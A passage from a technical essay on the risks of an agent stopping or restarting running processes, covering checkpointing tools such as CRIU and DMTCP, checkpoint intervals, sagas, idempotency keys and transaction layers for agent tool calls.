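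One common cause is the environment, a set of named values such as file locations and passwords that each process receives when it starts. If a user set several of these values in a terminal before starting a server there, an agent that restarts it from another shell will not supply them. The server may then fail at once, or it may fall back on a default, which is harder to notice. For instance, a program that has lost the value specifying its graphics processor may start on one where a colleague's job is already running. Under systemd, the values come from the service manager and the service's own settings, so a value that an agent sets in its shell has no effect on a service it restarts through systemd.

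The files a process read at startup may have changed since. A server that started in March may still be running on the settings it read then, although somebody introduced a mistake into the settings file in June. Nobody notices until the agent restarts the server in December and it fails to start. A software update can cause the same problem. In these cases the old process was the last working copy of the service, and the agent cannot restore it by running the start command again.

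Other services cannot start without help. Some need a person to type the password for an encrypted key. Some cannot start because a lock file is left over or another program has taken their network port. The service manager systemd will not restart a service if the SendSIGKILL setting is off and processes from the previous run remain.

Repeated restart attempts can prolong an outage. When a service is set to restart automatically, systemd by default waits a tenth of a second between attempts and allows five starts in ten seconds. A service that crashes immediately can use up all five in about a second. Systemd then stops trying, and the service may stay down until somebody intervenes, even if it crashed only because its database needed a few more seconds to be ready.

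### Changing a process while it runs

An agent can sometimes avoid a restart by making the process reread its settings. Many servers do this when they receive SIGHUP, and some check the new settings first. The web server nginx, for example, keeps running with its old settings if the new ones are invalid, whereas a restart with invalid settings would leave nothing running. But SIGHUP reloads settings only in programs written to respond that way, and an agent that sends it to sweep.py to reload its settings will kill the process.

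Changing a file that a process is using can have no effect, take effect later or crash the process immediately, depending largely on whether the agent replaces the file or writes into it. If the agent creates a new file and renames it over the old one, a process that has the old file open keeps reading the old contents. If the agent writes into the existing file, the process may read the changed contents immediately. This is especially dangerous for a file mapped into the process's memory, such as a shared library or a large data set. If the agent shortens a mapped file and the process then reads past its new end, the process receives SIGBUS, which ends it by default.

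An agent that empties a log file to free space can cause a less serious version of the problem. If the process writing to the log opened it in append mode, it continues from the new end of the file. Otherwise it continues from its old position, and the file appears to grow back to its former size, with a long run of null bytes at the start.

Python normally reads a whole script before running it, so an edit to sweep.py does not affect the copy already running. But a large program may load some modules only when it first needs them. If an agent edits the project during the run, the program can end up with old versions of some modules and new versions of others, an untested combination. It may then fail hours later, when it loads the module that saves the results.

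Editing a running script is riskier in the shell bash, which reads the script as it goes. After each external command finishes, bash continues from the same numerical position in the file. Suppose a script is waiting for a long command to finish, and its next line is "test -f copy.csv && rm results.csv", which deletes the results only if a copy exists. If an agent removes a 20-character comment from higher up and its editor writes into the existing file, everything below the comment moves 20 characters towards the start. When bash resumes, it skips the first 20 characters of the line, which are the check, and runs "rm results.csv". Renaming a new version over the script avoids this because bash keeps reading the old file.

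### When pausing is safe

SIGSTOP pauses a process without losing its data in memory, its open files or its place in the program, and SIGCONT resumes it. The Linux manual calls a paused process "stopped", which is easy to confuse with one that has ended.

Pausing is harmless if the process is only calculating and nobody is waiting for it. Pausing sweep.py for an hour delays it by an hour but loses none of its results. An agent that needs the processor for a short, urgent test could pause the script and resume it afterwards. Pausing is less useful for freeing memory, because the process keeps all its memory, although the kernel may move some of it to disk.

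Pausing a process can cause losses because time limits keep running and data keeps arriving. A remote server may close a connection that has gone quiet, and a Slurm job that a user pauses from inside continues to use up its time limit. A paused program that records a sensor misses the readings that arrive once its buffers are full. Some services have to report to systemd at regular intervals, and systemd ends any that miss a deadline, by default with SIGABRT.

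A pause can corrupt data. Some systems give a process temporary permission to write to shared data, which it must renew every few seconds. If an agent pauses the process, the permission can expire and another machine can take over. When the agent resumes the first process, that process may not notice that it has lost permission, and both machines briefly write to the same data.

On Linux, pausing and resuming a process can make some operations that wait for network data or other events fail with an error, even though nothing is wrong. According to *signal(7)*, other systems do not behave this way, so a programmer may not have planned for the error. A program that treats it as fatal will exit.

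Closing the shell can also end a process that the agent has paused. If a parent process exits and leaves a process group with no link to the rest of the session, and any member of the group is paused, the kernel sends SIGHUP and then SIGCONT to the whole group. *orphaned_pgrp_SIGHUP.c*, a short demonstration program, sets up this situation with child processes that pause themselves and a parent that exits after three seconds. If the agent paused sweep.py to protect its results and then logged out, leaving the script in such a group, SIGHUP would end the script and the results would be lost. Starting the script with nohup prevents this by making it ignore SIGHUP.

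If a process is paused, the kernel holds SIGTERM until the process continues, so even a program with a good handler cannot start saving. Systemd allows for this by sending SIGCONT straight after SIGTERM. An agent that has forgotten about the pause might conclude that the process is ignoring SIGTERM and send SIGKILL, which takes effect at once without running the handler.

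## When can a stopped computation be resumed from saved state?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a computation's state that the computation can resume from. A program can save its own checkpoint, writing out only the data its programmer knew it would need, or a separate tool can copy the whole process from outside. The researcher's script, sweep.py, has no code for saving its progress, so only a copy made from outside could preserve its 4,100 results.

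### Checkpoints that a program saves itself

A few lines of code would have made sweep.py resumable. The script could have saved each setting's number and result to a file as soon as that setting finished, and skipped any settings already in the file when it restarted. Stopping it would then have lost only the setting in progress, about five seconds of work. If the script starts from a fixed random seed, though, a resumed run repeats the random sequence from the beginning, so setting 4,101 gets the numbers that setting 1 used. The researcher could avoid this by saving the random generator's state with the results, or by giving each setting its own seed.

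Training a neural network is harder to resume because every step depends on the one before. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, and each step uses a different batch of training data. A complete checkpoint of such a job has at least four parts:

| Part | What it contains | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's current numbers | Training has to start again |
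| Optimizer state | Running averages from earlier steps, which help set the size of the next one | The first steps may be badly sized, and the model can get worse before it recovers |
| Data position | How far the job has got through the training data | The job repeats some examples and may never reach others |
| Random-number state | The state of the generators that shuffle the data and add randomness to training | The run diverges from the original, and the saved data position may refer to a different order |

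Most jobs also save the step number, because the size of the adjustments usually follows a schedule.

Only missing weights cause an obvious failure. If one of the other parts is missing, the job may start normally and report plausible numbers for hours. A folder named "checkpoint" may contain only weights, since a finished model can be used without anything else. File size can indicate whether the optimizer's state was saved too. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two averages for every weight, so a full checkpoint is about three times the size of the weights if all the numbers have the same precision.

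Large jobs spread a checkpoint over many files. According to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025), each process writes its large arrays of numbers separately from its other data, which it typically converts to bytes with Python's pickle module. When the job resumes, each process reads back its own files, so a single missing file can make the whole checkpoint unusable.

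### How much work a stop loses between checkpoints

Saving takes time, so programs rarely do it after every step. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) measured the delay when training a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on four GPUs. Each step took 1.0 second without saving, and about 10 seconds when the job saved a checkpoint after every step.

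Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, calculated the best compromise. Let *C* be the time it takes to save, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the running time. A failure at a random moment loses half an interval on average, so failures waste a share *T*/2*M*. The total is smallest when

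*T* = √(2*CM*)

If saving takes 2 minutes and the job fails once every 24 hours on average, *T* is √(2 × 2 × 1,440), or about 76 minutes. A stop at a random moment loses about 38 minutes of work on average. Young's formula assumes that saving is quick compared with the time between failures. *A Higher Order Estimate of the Optimum Checkpoint Interval for Restart Dumps* (Daly, 2006) adds corrections for slower saves, but here they change *T* by only a minute or so.

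Jobs that fail more often should save more often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while Meta was training one of its Llama 3 models. At that failure rate, if saving took 2 minutes, the best interval between saves would be 27 minutes.

The formula gives how often a careful operator would save, but the job the agent is considering stopping may save once a day or never. If the agent can see when the last checkpoint finished, it doesn't need the average. The work lost by stopping grows from almost nothing just after a save to nearly a whole interval's worth just before the next one.

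Losing the same amount of time wastes more compute on a larger machine; 38 minutes on 504 GPUs is about 320 GPU-hours. Restarting can also take longer than repeating the lost work. Lablup describes a period when a large training job took over eight hours to initialise because its processes were competing for locks while loading data.

### Copying a whole process from outside

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is an open-source Linux tool that saves running processes to files and can later restore them, even if the program has no code for saving its own state. It freezes a process and its children, then copies their memory, their registers and the kernel's records of their open files. To restore them, it creates processes with the same PIDs, puts the memory back at the same addresses, reopens the files at the same positions and lets the program continue from its next instruction.

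CRIU normally records an open file's name and the process's position in it, but not the contents, so the file must still exist in the same condition when the process is restored. If the file was deleted while the process still had it open, CRIU copies the contents too, but by default only if the file is no larger than one megabyte, which would exclude most large logs.

The CRIU command "criu dump" kills a process after copying it, so an agent could destroy a process while trying to back it up. If an agent ran the command on sweep.py with the default settings, the 4,100 results would depend on an untested copy. The option "--leave-stopped" keeps the original process paused, and "--leave-running" lets it continue.

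CRIU's "--leave-running" option lets a process continue after its state is saved, which the manual calls "pretty dangerous". The process may then delete files or exchange data over the network, so the saved memory no longer matches the current files and connections. The manual recommends saving the file system at the same moment. The risk is small for sweep.py because it writes nothing until its last step.

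A process with a lot of memory may stay frozen for a long time during the copy. CRIU can shorten this with a "pre-dump", which copies most of the memory in advance and lets the process keep running. Each further pre-dump copies only what has changed since the last one, so the final copy is smaller. Some programs can save a consistent copy of their state while they run. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, creates a child process with its own view of the memory at that moment. The child writes this to disk while the parent continues to answer requests.

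### What CRIU and DMTCP require

CRIU usually runs with administrator (root) rights. Linux 5.9 added a narrower permission for checkpointing, but CRIU also needs permission to interrupt the process. Without root rights, it handles only processes that belong to the user running it, and some features don't work. Permissions granted only inside a container are not enough for some operations. In *CRIU* (2024), a set of trials for scientific computing, the tool could not capture even a simple C program from inside a container. Many coding agents work in containers and would face the same obstacle.

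DMTCP (Distributed MultiThreaded Checkpointing) needs no special rights, but somebody has to start the program under its control. NERSC's *DMTCP*, a guide from an American supercomputing centre, describes a launch command that connects the program to a coordinator and adds a thread to each process to carry out the coordinator's instructions. *dmtcp bringing checkpoint restart to python* shows how a user can save an entire Python session with DMTCP without changing the code. DMTCP would have protected sweep.py if the researcher had used it to launch the program at nine in the morning, but it can't be added at three in the afternoon, when the program is already running.

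Some of a process's state lies outside the process, where a tool may not be able to copy it. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* and CRIU's manual list the main cases:

| What the process is using | Can CRIU capture it? |
|---|---|
| The terminal from which somebody started it | Yes, with an option |
| A file lock | Yes, with an option, but this is safe only if no process outside the copy uses the lock |
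| An open TCP network connection | Yes, with an option, if the other end is still waiting after the restore |
| A hardware device | Generally no, although GPUs now have special support |
| A graphical display | No, because the display server holds part of the program's state |
| A debugger or tracing tool attached to it | No, until somebody detaches the tool |

If an agent has attached a tracing tool such as strace to find out what a process is doing, it has to detach the tool before CRIU can copy the process.

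Network connections are difficult to restore because CRIU can save only one end. While the process is down, CRIU blocks incoming packets so that the connection appears delayed, not closed, from the other end. But the other end may time out, and the connection will not work if the restored process has a different network address.

An agent with root access to the researcher's machine could probably save the state of sweep.py, which is a single process that only calculates. But it should first check that the saved copy will work on the machine where it will be restored. In the 2024 trials, a program compiled for one family of processors could be restored only on processors of that family.

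Developers can also build this kind of copying into an agent's environment. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines CRIU with snapshots of the file system, taken between the agent's actions, so that the saved memory and files match. Each CRIU copy contains only the memory that has changed. In tests on system and database administration, tasks took 1–3% longer with this method. *Planarian* covers only processes inside the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment for its commands.

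Guo and colleagues also compared existing tools and found that a "checkpoint" in some agent frameworks saves only the conversation and workflow progress, not running processes.

### GPU memory

A GPU has its own memory, which CRIU cannot read directly. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) solved this with new functions in the GPU makers' drivers. For NVIDIA GPUs, the driver blocks new GPU work and waits for current operations to finish. It then copies the GPU's memory into the process's ordinary memory, and CRIU saves the whole process as usual. Saving a job that was training an 8-billion-parameter language model on one H100 GPU took 77 seconds, and restoring it took 39.

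The restored job needed GPUs of the same type, in the same number and order, as the original job. A job saved on a machine with four A100 GPUs could not be restored on one with eight. Stoyanov and colleagues could save jobs that used several GPUs in one machine, but not jobs that used NCCL, the NVIDIA library that large jobs commonly use to exchange data between GPUs.

Support has improved quickly since then. In April, *Foundry* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's driver could not capture memory shared between processes, which ruled out models served from several GPUs. In November, NVIDIA (2026) released Snapshot, an open-source system that captures GPU programs running on Kubernetes. According to an AI-generated summary on the announcement, Snapshot supports several GPUs, with checkpoints of up to one terabyte across eight GPUs, and takes between 15 seconds and 5.5 minutes to make a checkpoint.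 The machine on which the program is restored must have the same GPU model and driver.

Snapshot is mainly a way to start more copies of a model server quickly. It would not preserve an arbitrary GPU process, because the program must include code to pause before the copy and continue after the restore. NVIDIA explained in an earlier post that once a server has connected to the rest of its cluster, CRIU cannot carry those connections over to a new address. NVIDIA therefore captures the server after it has loaded the model but before it connects. For a training job spread over several machines, the job's own checkpoints are still the practical way to resume.

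Copying everything can also be wasteful, because a tool working from outside the program cannot identify which memory the program still needs. In NVIDIA's tests, the checkpoint of one small model server shrank from about 190 gigabytes to 6 when the program released an empty cache beforehand. *LooseLeaf* (2026) examines computational notebooks, in which people run code one block at a time. It estimates that restoring a whole GPU session with CRIU would take a median of 4.4 seconds per block, whereas restoring only the data and libraries that the next block needs took 0.7 seconds.

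### When several processes depend on each other

Restoring one process may not be enough if it exchanges messages with others. Suppose process A returns to a checkpoint from before it sent a message to process B. B has already acted on a message that A, in its restored state, has not sent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls a set of checkpoints consistent if it contains no such contradiction. To remove the contradiction, B must also return to a checkpoint from before the message arrived.

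This can set off a chain of rollbacks called the domino effect. Suppose A and B both start at noon. A saves checkpoints at 1:00 and 3:00, and B saves them at 2:00 and 4:00. A sends B a message at 1:30, B sends A one at 2:30, and A sends B another at 3:30. Each message arrives immediately. At 4:30 an agent stops A, expecting to lose the 90 minutes of work since A's last checkpoint.

1. A returns to 3:00, so it has not yet sent its 3:30 message. B's 4:00 checkpoint includes that message, so B has to return to 2:00.
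2. B has now not sent its 2:30 message. A's 3:00 checkpoint includes it, so A has to return to 1:00.
3. A has now not sent its 1:30 message. B's 2:00 checkpoint includes it, so B has to start again from noon.

The agent has cost A three and a half hours and B four and a half, although both had saved recently.

Processes can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints. They finish delivering or record any messages still in transit, then save states that are consistent with each other. DMTCP's coordinator does this for the programs under its control. In a training job, the processes usually all save after the same step. If seven of eight processes have saved step 12,000 and the last has saved only step 11,000, the files from step 12,000 are not a usable checkpoint, and the job has to resume from an earlier step that all eight saved.

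Message logging lets one process recover without forcing the others to roll back. Each process records the messages it receives. A process that fails returns to its last checkpoint and reprocesses the logged messages in their original order. In the safest version, a process writes each message to durable storage before the message can affect any other process, which slows it down. Faster versions write the log later, but a failure can then lose the latest entries and force other processes to roll back.

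Replaying logged messages works only if the log fully determines what the process does. A program that also depends on the clock or on the timing of its threads may reach a different state when replayed. *OneBarrier* (2026), a system for recovering from failures, could not use replay for the database PostgreSQL because the order in which PostgreSQL's processes use shared memory varies from run to run. It instead used the checkpointing tool CRIU to save all of the processes together, and the restored database contained identical data.

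Neither method can take back a message that has already reached a person or an outside system.

### Databases and crash-only software

Many databases can recover from a forced termination because they keep a write-ahead log. Before changing its main data files, the database writes a description of the change to the log. It normally reports a transaction (a group of changes that must all happen or none) as committed only when the log entry is on disk. After a crash, the database starts from its last checkpoint, repeats the committed changes in the log and removes the effects of unfinished transactions.

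Killing a large database may therefore lose less work than killing a small script, but an unfinished transaction can still contain a lot. If sweep.py had inserted its 4,100 results into a database in one transaction and not yet committed it, killing either the script or the database would lose them all. The database would recover to a consistent state, but without the results.

How much a database can recover after a crash also depends on its settings. Some databases can report a commit before the log entry reaches the disk, which is faster but means that a crash can lose the latest transactions. PostgreSQL keeps its write-ahead log in a directory called pg_wal, which can grow very large. If an agent mistakes the files there for ordinary logs and deletes them to free disk space, the database may lose committed data or fail to start.

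Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, argued that programmers should design every part of an internet service to survive crashes. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering. Any program can crash, so it needs working recovery code anyway. A separate procedure for orderly shutdown adds more code, and if operators always use it, recovery goes untested until a real failure. Orderly shutdown can also be slower. In their measurements, Red Hat Linux 8 took 104 seconds to reboot cleanly and 75 seconds after a crash.

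The design requires a program to keep all important state in a separate store, such as a database, that can itself survive a crash. Other programs must be able to handle the program's disappearance, so they must set time limits on their requests to it. They must also be able to repeat a request without harm, since it may be unclear whether the first attempt succeeded. If the request was to charge a customer's card, a careless retry could charge it twice.

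An agent can forcibly terminate a program that meets these requirements and lose little beyond the requests in progress. But it can't assume that a modern web service meets them, and most scripts fall far short. The design also works poorly for long calculations. A service can store each order as it arrives, but a training job that saved its full state after every step would spend most of its time saving.

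### What makes a checkpoint good evidence

A checkpoint file may not be enough to resume a computation, so an agent should check the file's age, contents and storage location before relying on it. The agent should be more confident if someone has already restored the job from that checkpoint or an earlier one.

The checkpoint should be *recent*, because stopping the process loses the work done since the program captured its state. The agent should measure the checkpoint's age from that capture, not from when the file finished copying. An unusually old checkpoint may also mean that saving has failed. If a job normally saves every hour and the newest file is nine hours old, the disk may be full, and the agent should treat the process's memory as the only copy of the last nine hours' work.

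The saved state should be *complete*. A large file may still be growing when the agent finds it, and a job may have written only some of its files. Well-designed programs mark a checkpoint as finished in a separate last step. *CXLResume* (2026), a system for moving services between machines, copies the checkpoint to shared storage, makes sure the data has been written, and only then publishes a completion marker. The destination machine waits for the marker and checks the files before starting the service. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes a system that reports a checkpoint as ready only after confirming its contents, even if the checkpoint job has already finished.

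The saved file should be readable by the program that will resume from it. The agent may lack permission to open the file, or a newer version of the program may not accept the old format. Loading the file in a separate process is a better test than checking its name and size. The agent should load only files it trusts, because loading a Python pickle file can run code hidden in it.

The checkpoint should be stored outside what the action will destroy. A program may save its progress every ten minutes, but to a container that Docker deletes when the program stops. In *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, durden described losing a long data import when a cloud coding agent's virtual machine failed. Staff at Cursor, which runs the service, explained that the conversation and the work committed to Git had survived. The import process, its terminal sessions and any uncommitted files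 had existed only on the lost machine. Checkpoints saved on that machine would have been lost too.

Finally, somebody should have *restored the saved state at least once*. Only a restore tests everything together, including the program, its settings and the machine. For a training job, the agent could start a second copy from the checkpoint, let it run for a few steps and compare its error with the error in the original job's log. A sudden jump would suggest that the checkpoint is missing something, such as the optimizer state. The test copy needs its own output folder, or it may overwrite the original job's files.

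This test is not always possible. The GPUs may all be busy, and a second copy of a program that sends messages or places orders would send or place them again. With CRIU, a restore on the same machine normally fails while the original process is still running, because both would need the same PID. The agent can instead look in the job's logs for an earlier successful restart, but this is weaker evidence because the code or the machine may have changed since.

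Restarts of large jobs often fail even when the checkpoint is sound, for example because of a faulty GPU or a network problem. Lablup studied 12 cases in which its system automatically retried a failed training job, sometimes many times. Only four ended with the job running successfully, and manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time. These jobs had already failed and had to be restarted, but an agent that stops a healthy job chooses to take the same risk.

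## Can effects outside the process be undone?

Restoring a process from a checkpoint doesn't take back the messages it has sent. Suppose a billing program saves a checkpoint at 2:00 and charges a customer $80 at 2:05, and an agent kills it at 2:10. The restored program has no record of the charge in memory, so it charges the customer again.

Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't take back money it has dispensed. So before a system sends any message to the outside world, it must make sure it can later recover the state from which it sent the message. The billing program could save a checkpoint just before each charge, but each charge would then have to wait for the save.

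A program that saves a checkpoint before each charge can still charge a customer twice. If the agent kills it just after a charge, it restarts from the checkpoint and sends the charge again. If the program instead records the charge as done before sending it, a kill between the two steps leaves the customer uncharged. Changing when the program saves can't prevent both errors, because the program's disk and the bank's records never change at the same instant.

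### Sagas

Long database transactions hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database guarantees that either all the smaller transactions finish or compensating transactions amend what the saga has done so far.

Programmers usually label the steps *T*₁ to *Tₙ* and their compensating actions *C*₁ to *Cₙ*. If the third of five steps fails, *backward recovery* cancels the two finished steps, most recent first, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The full sequence is then *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁. *Forward recovery* retries the failed step and continues to *T*₅. It needs no compensating actions, but the remaining steps must be able to succeed eventually.

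A saga can use both backward and forward recovery. It recovers backward if it fails before a chosen step, called the pivot, and only forward if it fails after that. arc42's *saga pattern*, a software design guide, warns against placing an irreversible action, such as a payout or an e-mail, before the pivot. The action should be the pivot itself or a later step that the program can safely retry.

Either kind of recovery needs a saga log that outlasts the process. Educative, a programming course site, describes the log as a record of which steps are complete, which are pending and which compensations a failure would require.

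### A migration script killed between two steps

Suppose an online shop is moving its orders to a new database. A script, migrate.py, does this in four steps:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| *T*₁: copy all existing orders to the new database | *C*₁: delete the copy |
| *T*₂: change a setting so that the website uses the new database | *C*₂: restore the old setting and copy any newer orders back |
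| *T*₃: e-mail 2,000 customers a new link to their invoices | None, though the shop can send a correction |
| *T*₄: delete the old orders | None, unless somebody has a backup |

Just after *T*₂, an agent kills migrate.py to free memory. The website continues to take orders, and both databases are intact. The old one contains the orders up to the switch, and the new one contains those plus all orders since. No customer has received an e-mail. An agent that investigates an hour later sees two nearly identical databases, and could easily mistake the one in use for a leftover copy and delete it.

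The log entry "*T*₂ finished" would be enough to continue the migration but not to undo it. To run *C*₂, the agent also needs the old value of the setting and the number of the last order that *T*₁ copied. The log should record the start of each step as well as its end. A start without an end means the step may have happened completely, partly or not at all.

Whether it is safer to finish or to undo depends on where the script stopped:

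| When the script stopped | Usually safer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| During *T*₁ | Undo | The website still uses the old database, and the copy is incomplete |
| Between *T*₁ and *T*₂ | Undo | The copy lacks any orders placed since, so switching to it now would hide them |
| Between *T*₂ and *T*₃ | Finish *T*₃ | New orders exist only in the new database |
| During *T*₃ | Finish *T*₃ | Undoing the move would break links that customers already have |
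| Between *T*₃ and *T*₄ | Wait | The old orders do no harm, and deleting them removes the last way back |

Suppose 40 customer orders arrive in the hour after *T*₂. If the programmer wrote *C*₂ to restore the old setting without copying orders back, the 40 orders disappear from the website. *C*₁ then deletes them, even though both compensating actions worked as written.

### Why compensation is not inversion

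The 40 orders are at risk because the steps of a saga take effect one at a time, and other people can act on the results before the saga ends. The warehouse may already have shipped 12 of the orders. The shop can refund those customers, but it may not get the goods back.

A compensating action can also arrive before the action it is meant to undo. In arc42's example, a charge times out, the saga treats the charge as failed and issues a refund, and then the charge goes through. If the payment service ignored the refund because there was nothing to refund, the customer has paid for a cancelled order. arc42 recommends testing for this by delivering the compensation first.

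Compensating actions can fail, too. A hotel's cancellation deadline may have passed, or the agent may kill the program halfway through *C*₂. Programmers therefore try to make compensating actions safe to repeat, but if one keeps failing, a person has to step in.

Some steps have no compensation. The description of a saga library on Lib.rs, a catalogue of software packages, discusses two possible policies for these steps, which are to pause the saga for an operator or to let it move only forward. It also covers the problem of two coordinators working on the same saga. If a service manager restarts migrate.py while an agent is undoing the migration by hand, the script will copy orders into the new database while the agent deletes them.

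### Idempotency

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, which can be written as *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Setting a memory limit to 4 gigabytes is idempotent, but raising it by 1 gigabyte is not. Charging a card is not idempotent unless the payment service can detect a repeated request.

Restarting a process often repeats its requests. Many companies distribute work through a queue, which keeps each job until a worker process confirms that the job is finished. If an agent kills a worker after it has charged a card but before it has confirmed the job, the queue gives the job to another worker, which charges the card again. In the migration, repeating *T*₂ is harmless, but if the script stopped after 600 of its 2,000 e-mails, repeating *T*₃ sends 600 people a second copy. If the script had logged each address as it went, at most one person would get a duplicate.

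An agent could check whether a request has taken effect before repeating it, which works if the effect is visible by the time the agent looks. However, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) points out that a service may carry out a request after the client has stopped waiting, or carry it out partly, more than once or not at all. If an agent tries to charge a customer and then finds no charge, the service may have dropped the request or may be about to act on it. Retrying could charge the customer twice, and not retrying could leave them uncharged. The paper proves that if requests can take effect late, no policy based only on observation can guarantee exactly one effect.

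An idempotency key is an identifier that a client attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service acts on each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. A client that doesn't know whether an earlier attempt took effect can therefore safely resend the request until it gets an answer. If a request contains many items, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

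The retry has to carry the same key, and the service has to remember it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time:

*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The same inputs always give the same key, but a retry gets a new key if it falls in the next block of time or its message is slightly different. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids the wording problem by using only selected fields of the request. Its keys expire after 24 hours by default, so if a script fails on Friday and somebody restarts it on Monday, the service will treat its requests as new.

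Keys that a language model makes up are less dependable. A pilot experiment in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) found that they did not reliably prevent duplicates, even when every call had to include one. Calculating keys from each call's content would catch most duplicates, but it could also block a legitimate repeat, such as a second $20 payment into the same account. No key prevents a recovering agent from making a new mistake, such as deleting the wrong record.

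The same problem arises when the process an agent kills is itself an agent. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five agent frameworks resume interrupted work, using scripted tests without a language model. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat completed work after a planned interruption, but after a SIGKILL it repeated work it had already recorded as done. CrewAI 1.15.2 reran completed steps, contrary to its documentation.

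Khan also had several processes resume the same run, which was waiting for a person's approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, the approved action happened once for every process that resumed. An agent that starts a second copy of a workflow because the first seems dead could cause this kind of duplication.

### SagaLLM

Several research systems build these ideas into the layer between an agent and its tools. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs every operation with a compensating one before a workflow begins. In its travel-booking design, the steps are a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the train booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight to Berlin, paying any cancellation fees.

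SagaLLM's log has three parts. The first contains the data the workflow is changing, such as the bookings. The second records each operation's inputs, outputs and status, along with the model's reasons for the operation and what its compensation requires. The third is a graph of which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. SagaLLM uses this graph to work out what a failure affects, so it can replan only that part of the trip.

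Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on scheduling but did not test cancellation. They compared it with four language models on four planning problems and reported individual cases rather than success rates. In one case, friends are driving to a wedding when, at 1:00, an accident near the airport triples journey times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:00, although he had arrived there at 12:40. A record of completed actions would guard against that mistake, and an agent taking over a half-finished migration could make a similar one. However, the models tested date from early 2025. The experiments also don't show how often SagaLLM's compensations would succeed with a real airline or hotel, and the design assumes that each operation has a compensation and that SagaLLM has recorded enough to run it.

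### Atomix

Compensation comes too late for an e-mail. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore delay some effects until the agent's other work has succeeded. The agent calls each tool through an adapter, a small piece of code that tells Atomix what the call affects and what kind of effect it has:

| Type of effect | Example | When it happens | If the transaction fails |
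|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Hotel reservation | Immediately | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Confirmation e-mail | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the e-mail |

A transaction here is a group of actions that should succeed or fail together. When the agent asks to send an e-mail, Atomix replies that it has queued the message. Once the group is complete, Atomix closes it to further additions. It then waits until no earlier work can still affect the data the group has read or changed. Each transaction *T* has a sequence number *e*(*T*), and each resource *r* has a marker, frontier(*r*), that advances as earlier work finishes. *T* can commit only when

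frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it used

In Atomix, transaction 7 can't commit a change to a customer's order while transaction 5 is still changing that order. If transaction 5 alters something transaction 7 has already read, Atomix cancels transaction 7 and retries it with the new data.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix and seven other methods on 30 customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or unresolved effects. Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the calls did almost as well, with 16 tasks. The other six methods, including saga compensation, succeeded on between 0% and 7% of tasks. Even without faults, the agent completed only six of ten tasks, so Atomix recovered from most of the faults that affected the outcome.

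The difference from checkpoints was clearer when the effect was irreversible. In 500 trials per method, a workflow failed and its e-mail should not have gone out:

| Method | E-mails sent wrongly, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating calls | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the e-mail tool misclassified | 300 |

Two other methods that held e-mails back also sent none wrongly, so holding them back seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. Those methods needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

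Atomix's protection depends on every call going through an adapter and on each adapter describing its tool correctly. The 300 wrong e-mails show how much a single incorrect label can matter. Atomix also can't ensure that two irreversible effects happen together, so it may send an e-mail before a payment fails. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that their prototype guarantees that each effect happens exactly once if Atomix itself crashes, so killing Atomix could bring back the original problem.

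### ACRFence

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when somebody restores an agent to an earlier point in its work. In their example, an agent sends Bob $500 with a randomly generated reference number and then crashes. After the restore, it sends the payment again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. They reproduced this with Qwen3-32B running in the coding agent Claude Code, using simulated services. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

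A restore can also bring back a used permission. Suppose a manager approves one deletion by giving the agent a single-use token. The agent uses it, and somebody then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again but doesn't remember using it. When the service checked only that the token was genuine, it accepted the token again in both trials, but it rejected every attempt at reuse when it kept a list of used tokens.

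ACRFence would record each irreversible call in a log that a restore does not rewind. When a restored agent makes a call, another language model compares it with the log:

- If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
- If it differs in something important, such as the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.
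- If it reuses a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before the call.

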